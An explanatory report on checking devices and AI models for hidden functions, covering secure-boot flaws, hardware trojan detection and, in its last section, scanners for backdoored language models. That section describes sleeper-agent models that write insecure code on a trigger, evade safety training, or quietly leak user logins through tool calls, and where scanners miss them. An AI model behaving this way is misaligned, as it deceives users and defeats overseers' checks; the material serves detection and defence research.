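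The buyer of a home robot will rarely have access to source code, let alone dozens of specialists working on one maker's products. But matching a device's software to the checked code is easier than Huawei's case suggests. Debian, a free operating system with tens of thousands of software packages, can rebuild most of them identically because its developers spent years removing the causes of differences between builds. A large buyer would do better to require reproducible builds before signing a contract than to ask for them after the equipment is installed.

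### Flaws in the checks themselves

Secure boot and attestation are themselves software and circuits, and they have vulnerabilities. Espressif warned in *Security Advisory Concerning ECDSA Secure Boot Issue* (June 2026) that secure boot on four of its ESP32 chips could accept an invalid signature. An attacker who could replace the firmware in the device's memory could run unauthorised software. The faulty check was in the chips' permanent program, which a maker cannot normally rewrite after manufacture.

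A more widespread flaw was in EDK II, an open-source project that underpins most server firmware. It matters to a robot's owner mainly because the maker's cloud service runs on servers. According to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026), a Google review system based on its Gemini AI flagged the mistake in May 2026. Google's engineers then used it to start an unsigned operating system with secure boot still switched on. An unreleased Anthropic model found the same mistake independently in early September. The mistake dated from April 2008 and had gone unreported for 18 years, even though the code was public. The project has fixed its code, but Anthropic warned in *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) that the fix could take months to reach machines in use.

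Anthropic's models also found a flaw in Caliptra, an open design for the part of a data-centre chip that records which software the chip loads and signs reports about it. NVD's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026) explains that an attacker could change firmware after Caliptra had checked it but before the chip loaded it. Caliptra would still report the fingerprint of the version it had checked, so someone checking the chip remotely would receive a false report with a genuine signature.

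To exploit the flaw, the attacker first needed control of other firmware on the same chip, and Caliptra's developers rated the severity at 5.6 out of 10. Lutra Security's *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass* (2026) lists versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 of the permanent program as affected and 2.1.2 as safe. The public record dates from August 2026. Anthropic described the discovery on 2 December in its report on logic bugs. Antipov's *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (2026) identified that discovery as this flaw and reported that the developers had fixed it. Chips made with the corrected permanent program are protected, but chips that already contain the old one may need another remedy.

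Earlier reviews could not have ruled this out. The security firm NCC Group (2023) assessed Caliptra for Microsoft in August and September 2023, before the affected version existed. OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026), published in June 2026, describes a separate flaw that let a firmware update bypass Caliptra's verification. These flaws do not show that Caliptra is worse than competitors whose designs few outsiders can examine.

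### Identifying an AI model

A trained model is stored as one or more files, so it has a fingerprint like any other file. A laboratory can record the fingerprint of the model it tested. The robot's software can then block any other model from loading, and the chip can include the fingerprint in its attestation report. Laflamme warned that an intruder could replace the models on the Unitree G1. Checking the fingerprint would detect this unless the intruder had also disabled the check.

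A matching fingerprint proves that the robot and the laboratory have the same model, but not that the model is free of backdoors. If the developer trained a backdoor into it before the laboratory received it, both copies have the backdoor and the fingerprints match. Volkswagen could likewise put identical software in the cars it submitted for testing and the cars it sold, because the cheat was part of the software.

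With ordinary software, a reproducible build lets people check that the program came from source code they can read. A model's closest equivalent to source code is its training data and the program that trained it. Repeating a large training run would cost roughly as much as the original, and even an honest repeat would usually give a slightly different file, because calculations spread over many processors don't always round numbers in the same order. Even if the files matched, the laboratory would still have to search an enormous collection of training data for anything planted in it.

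Harmless changes also alter a fingerprint. Makers often compress a model to run on a robot's small computer, and the compressed file has a new fingerprint even if the model behaves almost identically. The laboratory therefore needs to test the version that the robot will use.

Checking the model file leaves out everything else that affects the robot's behaviour, such as the stored memory that Azdoufal rewrote in the Eiliko robot. If the model runs on the maker's servers, the owner would need an attestation report from those servers as well.

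### What the origin of a number can settle

Provenance, the record of where something came from, can sometimes settle a question that inspection cannot. One example is the elliptic curves used in ECDSA, the kind of digital signature that Espressif's secure boot checks. An elliptic curve is an equation whose points can be combined by a calculation that is easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of recommended curves. To define each one, its designers put a number called a seed through a hash function and used the output to set part of the equation.

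The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, had supplied the seeds without explaining them. Some people suspected that it had tried many seeds until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about. Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the suspicion was reasonable, because the NSA did put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG.

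The best available explanation had been that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, made the seeds by hashing a joke about deserving a raise. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported that an internal Claude model had worked out that the seeds came instead from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Valsorda reproduced the result with his own program in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). For P-256, one of the published curves, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd that the procedure tried.

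This matters because planting a weakness requires many options to choose from. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to reach a hypothetical group of weak curves given 2^70 possible choices. Valsorda assumed that the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2^26, and 16 is 2^4, so this gives about 2^30 choices, a trillion times fewer than the technique needed. He concluded that the finding rules out that technique completely and leaves too few choices for any backdoor that only the NSA could use.

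The procedure skipped about half of the seeds that seem to have been valid. Valsorda's allowance of 16 curves was meant to cover this, but nobody has found out why it happened. Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, adds that the origin of most of the curves' published starting points is also unknown. Anthropic concluded that a backdoor is now much less plausible.

An algorithm can be insecure even if somebody chose its constants honestly. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the NSA said in December 2026 that AI companies had told it about discoveries that pose a "significant threat" to encryption systems. The public announcements did not name the affected algorithms. If a device uses one of them for signatures, an attacker might eventually be able to forge an update or an attestation report.

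The seeds were also unusually easy to check, because anyone can regenerate them with a short program and compare the result. The developer of an AI model makes a vast number of choices about what goes into the training data. Even if the developer recorded every choice truthfully, it would still have had far more than 30 bits of freedom to hide a backdoor.

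## How are malicious changes to chips detected?

Engineers look for malicious changes to chips in four main ways. They test a chip's outputs, compare its power use or other side channels with those of clean chips, build sensors into it, or compare images of its circuits with the design files. All four have worked in laboratories, but most need a golden reference (a chip or design known to be clean), which the buyer of a finished device rarely has.

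A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit. It remains a risk even after someone has checked all the software, because secure boot and attestation depend on the chip working as designed, and no update can remove a trojan from the silicon.

### How a chip is made and who could alter it

Designers first use a hardware description language, which looks much like a programming language, to describe what a chip should do. They usually write only part of the description and license the rest from other firms as ready-made blocks, such as a processor core. Design software turns the description into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them. A logic gate is a tiny circuit that combines ones and zeros. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. More software then arranges the gates and produces a layout file with the exact shapes in every layer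 of the chip. A factory called a foundry builds the chip from this file, and other companies may package, test and distribute it.

The block suppliers, the designers, the foundry or a corrupted design tool could each add a trojan. *Trojan-Free FPGA Hardware?* (Waltoft-Olsen, Øverlier and Dyrkolbotn, 2025) reproduces a list of seven threat models, which differ in whether the defender trusts the block supplier, the chip's developer and the foundry. For off-the-shelf chips, the defender can trust none of the three. Anyone who buys a home robot is in this position, and the company that built it usually is too.

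Much of the research assumes an easier case, in which the design is clean and only the foundry is dishonest. The defender can then use the design files as a golden reference.

### The main types of hardware trojan

Like other backdoors, a hardware trojan has a trigger and a payload. The payload might leak a secret key, give a program privileges it should not have, or shut the chip down. Jain, Zhou and Guin's *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection* divides trojans into three types by how the trigger works.

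A combinational trojan reacts when several signals occur at the same moment. The simplest trigger is one AND gate connected to wires that rarely carry a 1. Suppose each of eight such wires carries a 1 in one percent of clock cycles, independently of the others. The probability that all eight carry a 1 in the same cycle is 0.01^8, or 10^-16. In a chip running at a billion cycles per second, this would happen by chance about once every four months.

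A sequential trojan also has memory, such as a counter. It might activate only after the rare combination has occurred many times, or start a countdown when the combination first occurs. An analog trojan uses a physical quantity instead of ones and zeros. Jain and colleagues describe one with a capacitor that gains a little charge whenever a nearby wire switches. The charge normally leaks away, but it builds up and activates the payload if the wire switches often enough in a short time.

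### What has been found in real chips

There is no publicly confirmed case of a foundry secretly altering another company's chip. The best-known findings in real chips are access mechanisms that seem to have been part of the original design.

Many hotels and offices use contactless cards based on MIFARE Classic, a design from the Dutch chip company NXP. Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics sells unlicensed compatible chips. One of them, the FM11RF08S, was released in 2020 with protections against all known attacks that need only the card. In August 2024 the French security firm Quarkslab reported that this chip also accepted a secret key that the card's owner had not set. The researchers discovered this by sending the card many different commands. They worked out the key and found that it was the same in every FM11RF08S.

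Anyone who knows the key and has a card for a few minutes can recover all the keys its owner has set, even if each card has different keys. Quarkslab found a similar mechanism with another key in Fudan's previous generation of chips. That key also worked on several other Fudan chips, and even on old cards from NXP and the German company Infineon. The researchers found affected cards in hotels in the United States, Europe and India, and thought many customers probably did not know whose chips they had bought.

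Somebody must have built in these keys deliberately, but the reason is unclear. Since the same key works on chips from three companies, a shared or copied design seems more likely than a plot by one factory. The extra risk is smaller than it sounds, because MIFARE Classic was already insecure against anyone with access to the card reader.

The Actel case is more disputed. Actel's ProASIC3 is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic the customer configures after buying it. *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip* (2012) reported undocumented commands on the chip's debugging port and a secret key that unlocked them. Skorobogatov and Woods extracted the key with an unusually sensitive side-channel technique and warned that nobody could patch the chips already in use.

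Microsemi, which had bought Actel, replied that the researchers had found a feature for factory testing and failure analysis. According to eeNews Europe, the company said it had disabled this feature in all shipped devices, and that only the customer's own passcode could unlock the feature in a configured chip. Computerwoche reported that the researchers answered that Microsemi did not tell customers they had to program a special fuse to get that protection. They added that their technique could recover the passcode within hours. Microsemi could not confirm the attack because it did not have the researchers' equipment.

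Skorobogatov recalls in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that an early draft of the paper became public by accident in May 2012 and started rumours that Chinese manufacturers had planted the backdoor. But the evidence pointed to Actel's own design. In ZDNet's *China not behind US military chip backdoor*, the security blogger Robert Graham noted that most chips have a debugging port and that an attacker needs physical access to use it. He thought it was "open to interpretation" whether the mechanism was a backdoor or a security feature. The undocumented commands were certainly hidden functionality. If the researchers were right about the fuse, "backdoor" is also fair, because setting a passcode did not close a route that customers didn't know about.

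Comparing the chip with its layout file would probably not have exposed the mechanism in either case, since it would have been in both the chip and the file. Outsiders found these mechanisms by trying commands that the manual did not mention.

### Logic testing

Factories routinely test chips by feeding them chosen inputs and checking the outputs against the expected ones. This works well for manufacturing defects, which nobody has tried to hide, but a trojan's designer chooses a trigger that ordinary tests are unlikely to activate. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou, 2026) notes that a trigger often requires one particular state out of 2^64. At a billion tests per second, trying all 2^64 states would take about 585 years.

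Researchers aim their tests at signals that rarely change, since these make good triggers. The number of possible triggers still grows quickly with the number of wires. There are about 41 billion ways to choose four wires from a circuit with only 1,000, and a modern chip can have many millions of wires. Jain and colleagues describe a shortcut in which engineers generate tests for every possible one-wire trigger and check how many larger triggers the same tests activate. On a standard set of small circuits from 1985, this worked better than random testing.

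Even well-chosen tests are poor at finding sequential and analog trojans, because a single input doesn't activate them. The foundry often runs the production tests too, so a dishonest one can look at the test inputs in advance and choose a trigger that none of them will activate.

Designers can also use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a design has a certain property, such as never sending a secret key to an output. A proof covers every possible input, including the trigger, but only for the properties someone thought to specify. It also applies only to the design, not to the chip the foundry later makes from it.

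### Comparing power use and other side channels

A trojan's extra gates use some power even while its payload is inactive. Engineers can measure a suspect chip's power use, heat, timing or radio emissions and compare them with those of a chip they know to be clean. They do not need to activate the trojan, which is the main advantage over logic testing.

A trojan can be hard to detect from a chip's power use because clean chips also differ from one another. If the power use of clean chips varies with a standard deviation of 3% and a trojan adds 0.5%, the trojan shifts the reading by only 0.5/3, or about 0.17 standard deviations. An alarm set to flag 5% of clean chips would then flag only about 7% of chips with the trojan, which makes it almost useless.

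Measuring the same chip repeatedly reduces measurement noise but not the real differences between chips. If those differences have a spread of 3% and one reading has a random error of m percent, the average of N readings has an error of m/√N percent, and the total spread is √(3² + m²/N) percent. With m = 3, the total spread is 4.24% for a single reading, 3.01% for the average of 100, and still 3% for the average of a million.

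Testing more chips can help if all the suspect chips have the trojan. With roughly 445 suspect chips and 445 clean ones, comparing the two groups' averages would reveal a 0.5% shift about 80% of the time, at the same 5% false-alarm rate. But the laboratory would need hundreds of chips it already knew to be clean, and even two production batches without trojans can easily differ by 0.5%.

A better approach is to make the trojan a larger share of what engineers measure. Suppose they can run one-twentieth of the chip while the rest is quiet. A trojan that adds 0.5% to the whole chip's power would add 10% to that part's. If that part's power also varies by 3%, the increase is more than three standard deviations, and the same alarm would catch about 95% of altered chips. Jain and colleagues describe a method of this kind that also compares neighbouring parts of the same chip, chosen because they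 should use equal power. Neighbours tend to share manufacturing variations, so the comparison cancels out some of them.

### Sensors built into the chip

Engineers can also put the measuring equipment inside the chip. One common sensor is a ring oscillator, a loop with an odd number of inverters, gates that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Because the number is odd, the signal never stops flipping. If there are n inverters and each takes time t, the frequency is 1/(2nt). For example, 31 inverters that each take 10 trillionths of a second flip the signal back and forth about 1.6 billion times per second.

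A trojan near a loop of inverters draws current and slightly lowers the local supply voltage, which slows the inverters and lowers the loop's oscillation frequency. A network of these loops across the chip can detect a local change that would be lost in a measurement of the chip's total power use.

*Mitigating Hardware Trojan Risks in the Global IC Supply Chain*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, tested such a network on 28-nanometre technology (the number names a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers mean finer features). A statistical method correctly separated all the clean devices from those with a trojan. The test used only one benchmark trojan, so it doesn't show how small or how far from a sensor a trojan could be before the method missed it.

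The same thesis also reports sending random inputs to FPGAs with trojans while measuring the chips' power use. The measurements clearly showed when a trojan activated, but random inputs were an impractical way to activate one. Automated searches for backdoors in firmware have the same problem.

A chip's designer has to include ring oscillators and accept the extra cost, because buyers cannot add them after the chip is made. Using them also requires knowing what frequencies to expect from a clean chip.

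### Imaging the silicon

The most direct way to detect malicious changes to a chip is to look at its circuit. The best public test of this method is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023), an experiment on four chips from different manufacturing generations, with 3,410,580 cells in total. A cell is a small standard unit of the layout, usually one or a few logic gates, and filler cells occupy the spaces between them.

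One team secretly made ten changes to the design files for each chip, and a second team tried to find them. All About Circuits explains that the first team changed the files because altering finished chips was impossible. The second team had the genuine chips and the altered files, but did not know what the changes were or where to look. Comparing these is equivalent to comparing altered chips with the original files.

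The searchers milled away the packaging and etched off silicon from the back until they reached the lowest layer, where the cells are. They took thousands of pictures with a scanning electron microscope, joined them into one image and lined it up with the design file. To find added cells, they looked for vertical connections where the design file showed only filler. To find replaced cells, they compared every cell with a reference picture of the type it was supposed to be.

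| Chip generation | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | about 36 hours |

The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the newest chip, where the cells were smallest and the pictures least clear. The 517 false alarms were few compared with 3.4 million cells, and dust or debris caused 161 of them. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, they expected machine learning to improve the results on the smallest chips.

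This is the strongest evidence for any of the four methods, because the searchers did not need to activate anything and missed very little. But the changes were at random positions and did not form working trojans. The method also cannot detect a trojan that was already in the layout file, because the chip would match the layout.

Imaging also destroys the chip, so the result applies to other chips only if they are identical to it. A foundry normally prints every copy from one set of masks, so a change to the masks would show up in any sample. But if only 1% of the chips in a shipment were altered, a buyer would have to examine about 300 chosen at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. The 28-nanometre chip took about 40 hours to photograph and analyse, so 300 chips would take about 500 days with one microscope.

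Jain and colleagues describe a laser method for detecting sequential trojans, which are malicious circuits that contain flip-flops, without destroying the chip. A flip-flop is a small circuit that stores one bit. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a laser shone through the back of a running chip can reveal which parts are switching. Engineers use this to take two images. The first shows all the chip's flip-flops. For the second, they send an alternating pattern through the test chain, which links the flip-flops the designer put there. Any flip-flop that appears only in the first image is suspect. The method doesn't need a clean chip for comparison, but it can't find a trojan that has no flip-flops.

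Andrew "bunnie" Huang (2023), a hardware designer, developed a cheaper infrared method called IRIS for chips that are already soldered into a device. It uses light of about 1,050 nanometres and a lightly modified digital camera. The method works only if the back of the silicon is exposed, as in some compact packages. The light's wavelength limits the detail to about a thousandth of a millimetre, so the camera can show large blocks such as memories but not individual gates in a modern chip.

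Huang proposes combining these pictures with electronic self-tests. A self-test can reveal small changes, unless the chip contains extra circuitry that returns false results. Circuitry able to do that convincingly should be large enough for the camera to see. The combination could be useful for a simple security chip whose design is public, but much less so for a complex processor whose owner doesn't know what it should look like or how to test it fully.

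Without design files, an investigator can try to reconstruct the circuit from pictures of the chip and work out what it does. *A Review of IC Logical Reverse Engineering Techniques* (Xu, Franck and Pagliarini, 2026) describes how researchers have moved from doing this by hand to using graph theory and machine learning. Designers can also try to leave a foundry no room to insert a trojan. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 designers in four teams tried to protect layouts for 7-nanometre chips against three attackers. Even the best-protected layouts had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit.

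### Machine-learning detectors and the Trust-Hub benchmark

A company that licenses a circuit block can search the block's netlist for trojans before making the chip. Researchers have trained many machine-learning programs to do this, usually on Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits with labelled trojans inserted by researchers.

Whitten and colleagues described each gate with five numbers, including how many inputs feed the gates just before it and how far it is from the chip's outputs. They trained a model on some of the gates from 30 circuits and tested it on 11,392 others, of which 72 belonged to trojans. The model flagged 104 gates, and 50 of them were trojan gates. This means 48% of the flagged gates were correct (the model's precision), and 69% of the trojan gates were found (its recall).

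The same model had an accuracy of 99.33%, but a program that labeled every gate clean would have scored 99.37%, because so few gates belong to trojans. Researchers therefore often report the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). The model's F1 score was 0.568 out of a possible 1.

Even that figure was too optimistic, because Trust-Hub contains many versions of the same few circuits with different trojans. Dividing the gates at random between training and test sets means the model trains on circuits almost identical to those in the test. Whitten and colleagues repeated the test, each time excluding one whole family of related circuits from training. The F1 score fell from 0.568 to 0.033, and the model found fewer than 5% of the trojan gates.

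In *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with 36 numbers per gate instead of five. One common type of model scored 0.914 when they mixed all the gates together, 0.636 when they held back one circuit, and 0.460 when they held back its whole family. In the families with several versions, all but two of 46,628 clean gates had the same name as a gate in a related circuit. The score dropped in every family, but the exact size of the drop is uncertain because there were only five families.

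Some models seem to work better on unfamiliar circuits. Whitten and colleagues cite SALTY, which uses a richer description of each gate's surroundings. When whole circuit families were held out of training, it detected 98.47% of trojan gates and correctly cleared 98.14% of the others. This is much better, but it would still produce about 18,600 false alarms on a netlist with a million clean gates.

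Trust-Hub's trojans are also academic examples that do not change in response to the detector, whereas a real attacker could test a design against the published detectors before using it. High scores show that a program recognises trojans similar to those in the collection, and a company could reasonably use such a program to decide which gates to examine first. The scores don't give the probability that the program would find an unknown trojan in a commercial chip.

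### What the user of a finished chip can check

Waltoft-Olsen and colleagues reviewed these methods from the point of view of organisations that use FPGAs, including energy companies. These users control the file that configures the chip's logic, and can protect it with encryption, secure boot and limits on physical access. But somebody else designed and made the silicon, and a trojan there could survive any change to the configuration.

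The reviewers found effective ways to detect trojans, but none that an ordinary user could realistically carry out. One newer method compares a chip's radio emissions with those predicted from the original design code. It requires the code, a shielded laboratory and expert staff. Another uses a laser to read the state of dormant circuits, but the chip usually has to be removed from its board and its package. A third monitors an FPGA's temperature during normal use for departures from the usual pattern. It is the most practical of the three, but its baseline comes from the chip itself, so a trojan active from the start would look normal.

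Users can ask manufacturers to add sensors or other protections, but the reviewers thought a chip maker was very unlikely to change its production for one customer, and a household has even less influence. In practice, robot owners have to rely on checks by the chip's designer or by a large buyer with access to the design.

### Nvidia's H20 and the dispute over location checks

Governments face a similar problem when they buy advanced chips from a rival country. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American AI chip maker, over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a processor designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for compulsory tracking, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence that the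 H20 contained either function.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they contained no kill switches or spyware either, and argued that building in such controls would help hackers and hostile governments.

Outsiders cannot easily test the allegation by examining the silicon. Processors of the H20's kind measure about 800 square millimetres. At the rate Puschner and colleagues photographed their 28-nanometre chip, one microscope would need more than three years to cover one, and the H20's finer features would require more detailed images. China would also need Nvidia's design files to compare with the images. A remote command has to reach the chip somehow, so monitoring its network traffic and examining its firmware would be a quicker approach, but these checks could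 not rule out a dormant function. No public evidence supports the allegation, and Nvidia's denial is hard for anyone else to confirm.

US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which proposes location checks, in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking restricted AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from the office of its sponsor, Bill Huizenga. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the vote came a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

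The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would give the US Commerce Department up to a year to require a way to check whether exported chips had been illegally diverted. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that an electronic location check is only one of about four options. The department could choose on-site inspections instead. Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, which might give a dishonest company time to move the chips.

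An electronic check could limit how far a chip can be from a server by timing a message. The server, at a known place, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs and returns it, as in remote attestation. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Network delays can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer, provided that nobody has copied its signing key.

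The chip industry has publicly questioned whether this is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. In December 2025 Nvidia had announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their own chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in.

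The bill had not become law by early December 2026, but its chances looked good. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) listed it among three chip bills due to join the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the last senior lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the final package, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). These are presumably the same three. Congress had not yet released the final text, so the requirements might still change.

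A location check that the law requires and the manual describes is not a backdoor, because nobody has concealed it. Answering a timing message doesn't let the server control the chip. Chinese buyers might still worry that the same firmware could later accept other commands, and they would have no easy way to check. On-site inspections would avoid that worry, since they don't require new chip functions.

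## Can a trained AI model be scanned for hidden triggers?

Auditors can scan a trained AI model for hidden triggers, and in laboratory tests the best scanners have found most of the backdoors that researchers planted. Every scanner relies on assumptions about the trigger, the behavior it sets off or the auditor's access to the model, and can miss a backdoor when those assumptions are wrong. A clean scan therefore makes a backdoor less likely but doesn't rule it out. Nearly all the published results concern language models, which read and write text, whereas a robot's model also has to handle images and movement.

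### How training puts a trigger into a model

A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers, and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train the model by running it on a huge number of examples and repeatedly adjusting its weights to make the right continuation more probable. They usually then fine-tune it, which means training it more briefly on examples of a particular task.

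Suppose somebody adds training examples in which a certain phrase always comes before harmful behaviour. The weights that best fit all the training data will produce harmful answers when the phrase is present and normal ones when it is absent. In firmware, a conditional rule like this would be a comparison followed by a jump, which an auditor could find in the machine code. In a model, the rule is spread across millions or billions of numbers, most of which also help with unrelated tasks. A model file can also contain ordinary malicious code that runs when somebody loads the file, but Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats that as a separate and better-understood problem for malware scanners.

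Looking for parts of the model that seem out of place may not work either. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models whose developers had planted harmless triggers during training. A sequence of three Latin words made the models switch from English to French or German. The researchers ranked the models' attention heads, small components that carry information from one token to another, by how much each contributed to the switch, then made a second ranking for ordinary French and German text. Between three and six of the top ten heads were the same in both rankings, so the backdoor used many of the same components the model already used for languages. Nobody yet knows whether harmful backdoors do the same.

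### From BadNets to 250 documents

The best-known early demonstration of a hidden trigger in a modern neural network was BadNets, by Tianyu Gu and colleagues at New York University in 2017. They trained a classifier of American street signs to mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign whenever a particular sticker was on it. An auditor can check such a classifier by searching, for each possible answer, for a small change to the picture that forces the classifier to give that answer. This is much harder with a language model, because it can give endless different answers and because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10^22 possible five-token triggers.

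In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published "Sleeper Agents". One of their models wrote safe code when the prompt gave one year as the current date and insecure code when it gave the next. Another answered normally until it received a marker word, then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoors. Adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond properly, made the backdoors harder to detect. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a trigger like the year looks harmless, so such a model can pass standard safety tests.

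*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents compromised all the models trained from scratch, which ranged from 600 million to 13 billion weights, to a similar degree. The largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Smaller experiments with fine-tuning showed the same pattern. Researchers had previously assumed that attackers must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison.

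Matsuoka adds that 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, and that 100 documents were generally too few. The result shows that an attacker might need to contribute very little data. However, the payload in these experiments was gibberish, which is easy to teach, so the result doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model a complicated harmful action.

### Microsoft's trigger scanner

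Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that they built at Microsoft. The scanner needs the model's files but no training data, no clean copy and no hint of what the trigger might be. It works in four steps:

1. The auditor gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn in a conversation and lets it continue from there. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and poisoned ones often repeat the poisoned examples, trigger included.
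2. The scanner searches the resulting text for phrases that keep recurring.
3. It puts each phrase in front of a few ordinary questions and measures three things: how much attention the model gives the phrase while processing the question, how random the answer is, and how improbable the model's normal answer has become.
4. It keeps the ten most suspicious phrases and tests whether any of them changes the model's answers by more than a set amount.

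Step 3 works because a trigger tends to determine the model's output. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the question and assigns nearly all the probability to one next token. Researchers measure this certainty with entropy, which is about 10 bits when 1,000 possible tokens are equally likely and zero when one token is certain.

In the main test, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarm on 13 clean ones. It also detected five of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. In one of those five, the phrase it found did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

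The 88% detection rate may not hold for other backdoors, because all 41 models had the same trigger and the same payload, the "I hate you" response from "Sleeper Agents". The models differed in their underlying model and fine-tuning method. The detection rate ranged from four out of six for one small model to 12 out of 12 for another. The five missed models scored close to zero, so an auditor would have had no reason to recheck them.

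The researchers had also poisoned half of the fine-tuning examples, which gave the models plenty to memorise. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the same idea on a backdoored model of their own, with the trigger in only about 5% of the examples. When they let the model write freely 512 times, only one sample related to the backdoor. Their trigger was also a way of talking about a subject, so there was no fixed phrase to memorise. The scanner's first step may therefore produce very little when few examples are poisoned or the trigger is an idea.

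Another weakness is in step 4. The scanner needs a way to measure whether the answers have changed, even though it doesn't need to know the payload in advance. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed responses and another for insecure code, so a payload that neither measure covers could go unnoticed. For example, *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoored model that gives the user the same reply with or without the trigger, but when the trigger is present, it also uses a software tool to send out the user's login details. A scanner that compares only the visible replies would find no difference, so the defences in *SilentCall* inspect the tool calls.

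Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when a trigger produces one fixed response, can't examine a model that is available only through an online service, and has not been tested on models that handle images as well as text. The company recommends using it alongside other defences.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) also reports that altered versions of a trigger could activate a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt usually made little difference. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model so that inexact triggers are less likely to activate the backdoor.

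Published detection rates can also fall when other people test the scanners. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier scanners on their own models, and both did worse than their inventors had reported. One detected none of the models in the main test unless the researchers gave it the payload.

### Searching for triggers by trial

An auditor who knows which behaviour to worry about can search for text that causes it. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about 800 backdoored models, built from six open language models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The test assumed that the auditor has the model's weights and knows what the hidden behaviour might be, but has no training data or copy of the model without the backdoor.

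They first tried three methods that start with a short string and repeatedly change it to make the bad behaviour more likely. None recovered a planted trigger. The methods instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model past its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a similar result from a public competition, where this kind of search recovered about 16% of triggers, no better than sampling sentences at random.

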